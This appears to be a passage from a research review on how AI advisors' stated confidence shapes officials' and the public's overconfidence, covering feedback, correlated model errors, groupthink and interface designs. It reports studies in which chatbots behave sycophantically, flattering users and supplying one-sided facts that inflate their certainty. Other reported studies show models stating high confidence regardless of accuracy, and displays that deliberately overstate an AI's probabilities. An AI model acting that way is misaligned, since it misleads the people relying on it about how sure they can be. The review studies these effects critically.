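In the income experiment, half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. This feedback weakened the alignment between their confidence and the AI's. Once the AI was removed, participants who had received feedback were no longer significantly closer to its confidence than at the start, while those without feedback still were. The difference between the groups was modest, but it makes sense that people who can see their own record rely less on someone else's confidence.

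Research on whether feedback reduces overconfidence in general has mixed results. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that people became less overconfident when given feedback on their own performance. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports gains that lasted after the feedback stopped, but more feedback didn't increase them. The feedback also made forecasts more erratic. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave people a score after every question and told them after each block how over- or underconfident they had been, and found no improvement. Feedback therefore seems more reliable for teaching people about an AI's confidence than about their own.

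Officials rarely get feedback this good. If the official at the border asks whether a ceasefire will last the winter, she won't know until spring. With one clear outcome a month, she would need more than four years to match the 50 rounds in Li and Steyvers's experiment, and nearly 12 to see 140 answers. By then her agency would have replaced the AI many times, and what she had learned about one model might be wrong for the next.

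Outcomes may be unclear. A ceasefire can officially remain in force while both sides shell each other every night. A decision-maker's choice can also affect the outcome. If she withdraws the troops and fighting resumes, she can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the withdrawal caused the collapse.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show mathematically why this learning can be slow. Suppose the official has five levels of confidence and the AI has ten. She may have to learn the right decision for each of the 50 combinations. Over $T$ decisions, the total loss from not yet knowing the best policy can grow at least in proportion to

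$$\sqrt{5 \times 10 \times T}.$$

The average loss per decision then falls only with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many. The decision-maker can learn faster if the event is always more likely when either she or the AI is more confident, because she then needs only a cutoff for the AI's confidence at each level of her own. Even this assumes that she sees the outcome after every decision and can work out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

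When people don't see outcomes, they can judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) argue in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people give more weight to agreement or disagreement when they feel sure of their own answer. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and heard from four advisors. Even without feedback, they could tell better advisors from worse ones.

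This works less well for someone who isn't very accurate. If a person is right with probability $a$ on yes-or-no questions, an advisor is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Pescetelli and Yeung set the difficulty of their task so that participants were right about 70% of the time. A person with that accuracy agrees with an excellent advisor (90% right) on 66% of questions and with a mediocre one (60% right) on 54%. Officials in Friedman's survey were right only 57% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. An official with that accuracy would agree with the two advisors on 56% and 51% of questions, and would need a very long record to tell them apart. Since she is 90% sure, she will also treat most disagreements as the AI's mistakes, and may end up dismissing an AI that could have corrected her.

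Uncertainty about the future doesn't seem to make officials cautious by itself. *What Do We Really Know* (2025), an essay published alongside Friedman's survey, points out that historians usually know how events turned out, while practitioners have to decide beforehand. Even so, the survey found that practitioners were overconfident.

### How far the results apply to officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found similar overconfidence in officials and the public, which gives some reason to apply findings about the public to officials. But the two groups may respond differently to AI. The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave little weight to advice of any kind. They may still take on an AI's level of confidence, since people in the income experiment moved toward the AI's confidence even when they only watched it.

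People don't always become less confident when an AI signals uncertainty. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examined an AI that sometimes declined to answer, and found that this had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their own answers, whether or not they considered themselves experts. It did affect how much of the AI's advice they accepted. After seeing it abstain, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while others accepted less.

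If officials do align their confidence with an AI's, the effect could be good. Most people in the income experiment were less confident than the AI, but on hard political questions officials may well be more confident than a good forecasting system. The untrained officials in Friedman's survey assigned an average probability of 78% to the answer they favored. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project averaged 65% and were nearly calibrated. An AI that was as well calibrated on similar questions would also average about 65%, so officials who moved toward that level would become less overconfident.

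The risk is greater if officials mostly use AI for easy questions. An assistant that is correct 95% of the time about treaty dates and budget figures will rightly sound very sure of its answers. If an official then becomes equally certain of her forecasts about a ceasefire, the AI will have made her overconfident even though its own confidence was justified. The income and blood-cell experiments didn't test whether confidence transfers from easy questions to hard ones, and Colombatto and colleagues found no transfer between events of similar difficulty.

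### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would recruit officials through military colleges, as Friedman did, so that it didn't depend on a few volunteers. It would randomly assign them to four groups. One group would work without AI. The other three would see the same AI forecasts and reasons, but the probabilities would be well calibrated for one group, pushed toward 0% and 100% for another, and pulled toward 50% for the third. Any difference between these three groups would have to come from the AI's stated confidence.

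The officials would first answer questions alone. They would then make a series of forecasts, giving a probability before and after seeing the AI's. Afterward they would forecast new events without the AI, later that day and again a month later. The questions would range from easy to hard and have clear outcomes within a few months. Half of the officials in each group would learn the outcomes as they occurred, and the other half only at the end. Each official would also decide whether to commit resources based on some of the forecasts, because overconfidence matters most when someone acts on it.

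The main measure would be the gap between confidence and accuracy on forecasts that officials make alone. Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment with an overconfident assistant didn't measure this. If each official answered 40 such questions, the measured gaps might vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would then take about 210 officials per group, or 840 across four groups. That is a little under half the number Friedman surveyed in eight years, so the project would be large but feasible.

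If officials who saw the exaggerated probabilities became more confident in their own later forecasts without becoming more accurate, that would be the direct evidence the amplification argument now lacks. If the groups differed only while they could see the AI's forecasts, institutions could stop worrying about lasting effects and concentrate on the numbers they display. If the cautious version lowered confidence but the exaggerated one didn't raise it, as in the blood-cell experiment, AI advice would hold more promise for reducing officials' overconfidence than risk of increasing it.

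## When agreement between a person and an AI is weak evidence

People tend to feel surer when an AI advisor agrees with them, but how much surer they should be depends on how independent the AI's answer is of their own view and of what they have already heard.

Suppose the official at the border thinks a ceasefire is as likely to hold as to collapse, so her odds are 1 to 1. An analyst then tells her it will hold. In the past, he has said this four times as often before ceasefires that held as before ceasefires that collapsed, so her odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If an AI with an equally good record independently reaches the same conclusion, her odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI only summarized the analyst's report, she has no new evidence and should stay at 80%. If she counts the summary as a second source, she will be 94% sure on questions where she is right 80% of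 the time.

Two good sources will often agree simply because both are right, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that they depend on each other. What matters is whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, and the second repeats the first with probability $\rho$ and otherwise judges independently. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between their errors. Starting from even odds, the odds that they are right when they agree are

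$$\frac{4(4+\rho)}{1+4\rho}.$$

| Correlation between the sources' errors | Justified confidence when they agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 82% |
| 1 (the same source twice) | 80% |

### When the AI returns the user's own view

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy. An official who asks "Why will the ceasefire hold?" reveals what she thinks. The AI may also know her views from earlier conversations. Penn State describes a study of 38 people's everyday chatbot use that found stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree.

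Suppose a decision-maker is 80% confident that she is right, and an AI agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement is only 1.5 times as likely if she is right, so it should raise her confidence to 86%. Because the AI usually agrees with her, she should give more weight to its disagreement, which is four times as likely if she is wrong and should lower her confidence to 50%.

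Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test how agreeable chatbots affect people's certainty. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

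In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that a chatbot that validated people's views raised their certainty by about 4 percentage points and made their views 2.7 points more extreme. A chatbot that questioned their views made them 2.3 points less extreme, and the ordinary model had no significant effect on extremity. Later experiments covered other political topics and newer models, and tested the effects of praise and facts separately. One-sided facts drove the effects on certainty and extremity, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. An official could therefore ignore the flattery and still be misled by a selective list of facts. People also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased, so they were unlikely to discount what they heard.

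These effects are small, and views about gun control have no correct answer, so greater certainty about them isn't necessarily overconfidence. Personal disputes raise a similar difficulty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the paper's 2025 preprint, people who got agreeable replies rated themselves more in the right than people who got less agreeable ones, by about 62% in hypothetical disputes and 25% in discussions of their own conflicts. Both groups got replies from an AI, so the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have decided alone.

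Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational user can be misled if she assumes the AI is drawing examples from the world at large when it is actually producing examples that fit her guess.

Suppose 100 officials each think a ceasefire is 60% likely to hold. Sixty tell an AI they expect it to hold, and 40 say they expect it to collapse. The AI gives each official the kind of report she would probably see if her guess were right, so the report matches her guess 80% of the time. Fifty-six officials read a reassuring report and raise their estimate to 86%, while 44 read a worrying one and lower theirs to 27%. Every official is now more confident about the outcome, but their average estimate is still 60%. It would be 60% whatever was happening at the border, because the reports depended only on the officials'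 guesses.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. All three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and saw another set of numbers that followed the rule.

| Numbers the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
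|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Numbers chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Numbers chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary model became more confident, although 94% of them were wrong. The model may just have been continuing an obvious pattern, which is an unusually poor strategy in this puzzle because sets like 8, 10, 12 can never show that a guess is too narrow. The confidence figures are also less certain because 16% of the random group dropped out before their final rating, compared with 2% of those whose numbers fit their guess.

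*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the fear that sycophantic chatbots reinforce people's leanings. In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating taxes and sharing with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The default opening message to the chatbot included their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's side. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between those who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

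This is probably because the other 38% of the considerations included things people hadn't thought of. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. But it also raised people's certainty by 0.14, and the two figures are in different units, so we can't tell from them whether overconfidence grew. Another version, instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, reduced errors less and raised certainty more. The difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that sycophancy can increase overconfidence even when it doesn't push anyone's decision further the way they were leaning.

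Rewording a statement as a question may help. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found chatbots less sycophantic when the chatbots first converted a user's statement into a question. "Will the ceasefire hold?" is therefore safer than "I think the ceasefire will hold", though neither wording removes what an AI has stored about the user.

### When several offices consult similar models

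Suppose the foreign ministry and the army each tell an official that a ceasefire will hold. If both are repeating the same AI's answer, she has only one source. Using different companies' models only partly solves this, because the models often make the same mistakes.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok could research and forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The four agents picked the same result in 96 matches. Each agent was right about two thirds of the time overall, and about as often when all four agreed. If their errors had been independent, they would almost always have been right when they all agreed. The paper discusses eight matches that every agent got wrong, but its accuracy figures imply there were at least 28.

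The agents shared a source, the betting market, and their probabilities followed the market's almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast and Gemini in only 12% of its forecasts, but both gave probabilities close to the market's. So when two AIs give different reasons for the same conclusion, that is poor evidence that they reached it independently.

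Agents might differ more about a ceasefire, but models also share errors on tasks where there is no price to copy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two AI-written answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one of them was wrong, there was therefore about a 60% chance that another was wrong too, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

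$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. If the two advisors' errors in the ceasefire example above were this closely correlated, their agreement would justify about 85% confidence instead of 94%.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate pairs of models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

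Models' errors may also be more alike for events after their training data ended, which are nearly always the events officials ask about. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts on a prediction market's questions. The average correlation between their squared errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events, perhaps because the models all relied on similar base rates for the later ones.

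Taking the majority answer from many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Adding more independent opinions also does little good if they are poor. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all eleven was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

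It is less clear whether people who use these models are starting to share their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward those of three language models, but no further than the crowd's general movement toward the truth could explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to the models than most officials would.

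Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, but this figure overstates how much the models depend on each other. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who independently forecast 50% for every question would have a correlation of 1.

### Groupthink around an AI

Discussion can turn a group's independent judgments into a single one. Groupthink is the tendency of members to converge on one view and stop challenging it. If six advisers read the same AI forecast before a meeting, and this gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, their opinions are worth about as much as 1.7 independent ones. A minister who sees all six agree could easily overestimate how much evidence their agreement provides.

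In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts how AI would affect the US response to a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. One expert compared having an AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst might hesitate to contradict such an adviser, especially when time is short, and the group could settle on the AI's view without hearing from its most experienced members.

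The experts in the exercise didn't behave that way. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people present before trusting it. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think an AI could counter groupthink by criticizing the favored plan, suggesting unusual options or checking that the group has considered the main alternatives. Which effect is stronger would depend partly on how much experience the group has had with the AI's mistakes.

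If government departments build their own AI advisors, the best-funded departments would probably build the most capable ones. Those systems would tend to reflect their builders' assumptions, which would make their agreement with the department less independent. If the Defense Department's AI supports the Defense Department's plan, a president should give that agreement less weight than the same answer from a system built elsewhere.

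The exercise identifies ways things could go wrong or right but doesn't show how often either would happen. In the Nvidia experiment described earlier, talking with peers made executives more cautious, but the experiment didn't test the case that worries Chivvis and Kavanagh, in which a group discusses an AI's forecast together.

### Telling the AI to disagree

If an AI tends to agree with its users, an institution can instruct it to argue against the user, argue both sides, or withhold its view until the user has recorded her own.

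Disagreement lowers certainty, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, although people considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and might choose to ignore them. An AI that opposes whatever its user believes is no more independent than one that always agrees, because it would oppose her even if she were right. Its opposition is useful only if it brings up facts she can check. In the number puzzle, contradicting people's guesses made them less confident, but about twice as many people found the rule when they saw random examples instead.

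Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* how one-sided opposition can backfire. They asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 and state their confidence. The participants then questioned either one AI that argued for a randomly chosen side or two AIs that argued opposite sides. When a single AI argued against a person's answer, it talked people out of about half of their right answers and three quarters of their wrong ones. More people had started out right than wrong, so accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. At the same rates, someone who was right only 57% of the time, as Friedman's officials were when they said 90%, would have gained about 3 points.

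When people heard both sides, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% and the Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. When they heard from a single AI, whichever side it took, the Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. People who heard both sides were still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Its human experiments involved 507 people in total.

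| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing one side | 51% | 49% | 57% | 73% |
| Two AIs arguing opposite sides | 41% | 58% | 58% | 68% |

Hearing from a single AI made people much more confident but no more accurate. Hearing both sides from two AIs also made people more confident, but their accuracy rose by more than their confidence, so overconfidence fell. The two-AI group had started out less accurate, however, which left it more room to improve. Confidence was rated from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100, so the ratings aren't strictly probabilities, and the changes in confidence and accuracy are more informative than the gaps between them.

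Both experiments exaggerate the danger of a single AI, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a good advisor would. All participants also answered before hearing from any AI, so the experiments can't show how much committing to an answer first contributed to the results. Every claim had a known answer, unlike a forecast about a ceasefire next winter.

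## Showing uncertainty on the screen: which interface designs help

Suppose an official consults an AI advisor, which gives a ceasefire a 66% chance of holding. Her screen could show "66%", "I'm not sure, but I think it will hold", or a page of reasons, or it could hide the forecast until she has entered her own. Researchers have compared designs like these mainly by measuring how often people answered correctly and how often they followed wrong advice. Few studies asked people how sure they were of their own answers, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about overconfidence. Nearly all the participants were members of the public.

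### Showing a probability

A probability can help people decide which advice to doubt, as long as the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 272 American adults, who judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year and learned after each judgment whether they were right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. The researchers chose its eight mistakes so that its confidence was below 80% on four, which gave people a reason to doubt it, and above 80% on the other four, which misled them.

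The first column of the table gives each group's average accuracy. The other columns give estimates from the researchers' statistical model for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice questions right.

| What people saw | Right answers | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice when the AI was unsure | Followed wrong advice when the AI was sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
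| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% |

People who saw the AI's confidence did better than people without AI, and slightly better than the AI alone. But they were more likely to follow its wrong advice when it was overconfident. This roughly cancelled the benefit of seeing low confidence when the AI was wrong, so overall they followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw only the prediction. Nearly all of their gain came from following correct advice more often.

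Showing confidence would probably help more with an AI that had better resolution, as in the *Beyond Accuracy* experiment. Telling people only that the AI was 80% accurate didn't significantly change their scores, probably because one figure for the whole system doesn't show which predictions to doubt. Behzad and colleagues didn't ask people how sure they were of each answer, so the experiment can't show whether any display improved their calibration.

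### Saying where the system is weak

The study in the last row of the table tested a different idea: telling users what kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. It sorted people into groups by features such as age and working hours, and the screen showed how often the AI was right about people in the same group. An AI that advises on ceasefires could similarly report that it has a good record on ceasefires with outside monitors and a poor one on those without.

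Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing people a second model's prediction of whether the AI was wrong helped them judge when to trust the AI slightly better than showing the AI's confidence did. The evidence is weak, because the differences in how often people followed wrong advice weren't statistically significant, and average accuracy was a point lower. The second model was also right only 66% of the time about whether the first had made a mistake, so a better one might help more. For an official, there may also be too few similar ceasefires to calculate a useful figure.

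A system can also highlight cases on which experts are likely to disagree. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes an experiment in which an assistant for medical data did this and gave arguments for the competing answers. As a result, experts reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases. How accurately they revised the AI's labels depended on how relevant its arguments were.

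### Hedging in the first person

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

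| | Right answers | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% | 4.22 |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% | 4.30 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% | 4.27 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% | 4.34 |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 9 percentage points compared with no hedges, while their average confidence in their answers hardly changed. The hedges therefore probably reduced overconfidence, although a five-point confidence rating can't show by how much. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

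People who saw first-person hedges still did no better than people who had no AI, partly because this AI was no more accurate than a coin toss. A design that makes people warier of a much more accurate system would also lead them to reject some good advice.

The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people's accuracy was similar for unhedged answers (74%) and hedged ones (76%). The hedges may therefore have made people check every answer more carefully instead of helping them identify the wrong ones.

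People were also less willing to use the system again when it hedged in the first person (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of advisors who say they are "not sure". If officials can choose between systems, some may stop using the one that hedges.

Adding a number might help. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance that draws on this experiment, includes "I am 60% confident that…" among its suggested phrases. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

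A model may not express uncertainty when an official needs it to. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues review earlier research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. They also cite work in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. To make hedges reliable, a designer would have to tie them to the system's measured accuracy.

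### Explanations and their length

An explanation can make a wrong answer look right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see) with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right after they read the model's explanation. The experiments used 301 people and three models from 2022 to 2024.

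The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUC of its internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers to doubt, but little of it reached readers. Readers also overestimated how often the answers were right. The size of that error is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions, so readers who expected its usual performance would have seemed overconfident.

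A second round of experiments compared explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever best supports it. If so, an official who reads a full page on why a ceasefire will hold learns little about how likely it is to hold.

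The researchers then looked at what happens when the wording matches the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appears only when that confidence is low. They selected the responses in which the wording happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the AI's real accuracy and better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

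However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they had learned to doubt with a better one. When they overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI was right on 39% of those questions. An official who learns that a forecast is unreliable can do things a quiz taker can't, such as delay the withdrawal or send someone to check the facts. Better calibration could therefore help her even when she has no better forecast of her own.

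*Trusting the Tool* and Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers both say that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they help people check an answer. The review also reports that over-reliance falls when the AI criticizes its own output.

### Requiring a first estimate, and other forced checks

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought into AI advice an idea from medicine called the cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes a person think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are medical examples. The researchers tested three versions:

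- People chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The comparison groups had either no AI or one that showed its suggestion and explanation immediately.

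| | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with a forced check | 57% | 27% | 48% |

With the checks, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions instead of 64%, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging from the figures, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. At these rates, a forced check produces more right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A check might still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following a wrong forecast does far more damage than ignoring a right one, as it could at the border.

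The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the results don't show that asking for a first estimate works better than a delay or a button. Some people in the comparison group also saw a statement of the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. The researchers didn't measure people's confidence in their own answers. A first estimate has a practical advantage over the other checks because it records what the official thought before the advice, which lets her institution later score both that judgment and her final one.

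People found the forced checks more complex, and they tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the design. They may therefore look for ways around a check. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. An official in a hurry could type "50%" as her first estimate just to see the forecast.

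Buçinca and colleagues also report that the checks helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard, but this depends on the measure. Only that group improved significantly at choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement on questions the AI got wrong (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the rest). Both groups gained about 20 points at spotting which ingredient to replace.

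### The dispute over which number to show

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that people sometimes gave more right answers when the display overstated the system's best-calibrated probability, which most designers assume a system should show. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment or a person's income level. They answered, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. In earlier data, people had changed their response only about half the time, although the advice was usually more accurate than they were.

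The researchers used those data to work out how to alter the displayed confidence. If $p$ is the probability the AI gives to its preferred answer, the displayed probability $s$ satisfies

$$\text{logit}(s) = \alpha \cdot \text{logit}(p) + \beta.$$

This looks like the recalibration formula, but $\beta$ is never negative and always pushes the display toward the AI's preferred answer. For example, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the display shows 60% as 80% and 75% as 89%.

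The researchers recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the altered advice. Accuracy rose more with the altered advice, especially on paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% of the time. When they repeated those two tasks with British participants, the altered advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The "AI" was an average of other people's answers, but that matters little when testing how people respond to a number.

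These results don't show that people became better calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (a 50% guess) to 1 (certainty), counted it as negative when the answer was wrong, and took the average. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always says 75% scores 0.25. If she says 90%, she scores 0.40 with the same accuracy. The British participants gained about 0.15, so greater accuracy and greater overconfidence could both have contributed.

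In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiments with city photographs, by contrast, the well-calibrated AI helped people more than the overconfident one. Their AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 87% for the advice on cities in Vodrahalli's study. Exaggerated confidence makes people more likely to follow bad advice as well as good, so it should help most when the AI is much more accurate than its users.

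Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, altered the number for a different reason, to offset a bias described by prospect theory. According to this account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers calibrated an AI's forecasts, then adjusted them in the opposite direction. They based the adjustment on a curve from an earlier survey, in which a stated 90% feels like about 79%. Their formula displays a calibrated 80% as about 94%, a little above the 91% that the curve implies.

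In one experiment, 150 people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibration alone hardly changed how closely their decisions followed the forecasts, perhaps because the original forecasts were off by only 6 to 9 points on average. Adding the adjustment made decisions follow the forecasts more closely than calibration alone did, but people's stated trust in the AI didn't change. The researchers didn't test whether people made better decisions or whether their confidence was justified. Following the forecasts more closely isn't necessarily better, since a person who cancels a wedding picnic at a 30% chance of rain may be acting sensibly.

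The best number to show depends on what the institution wants. Suppose an AI tells an official that a ceasefire has a 70% chance of collapsing, and such forecasts come true 70% of the time regardless of her own estimate. Suppose also that she moves her estimate 30% of the way toward the number on her screen.

| Her first view | After seeing 70% | After seeing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% sure it will hold | 51% sure it will hold | 55% sure it will collapse |
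| 70% sure it will collapse | 70% sure it will collapse | 76% sure it will collapse |

The exaggerated number is better if the goal is to have more officials back the likelier outcome, because it changes the first official's mind. But it makes the second official's confidence less accurate, since she was already calibrated and is now 6 points too sure. It would also do less to correct someone who starts out 90% sure that the ceasefire will hold, because a forecast raised from 60% to 80% is closer to her own view.

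An institution might instead want people to judge better when they work without the AI. In the blood-cell experiment, deliberately cautious figures worked better for that purpose. But officials who commit troops or money according to how sure they are need a number they can act on, which is the strongest reason to show them calibrated figures.

### Whether altering the number is honest

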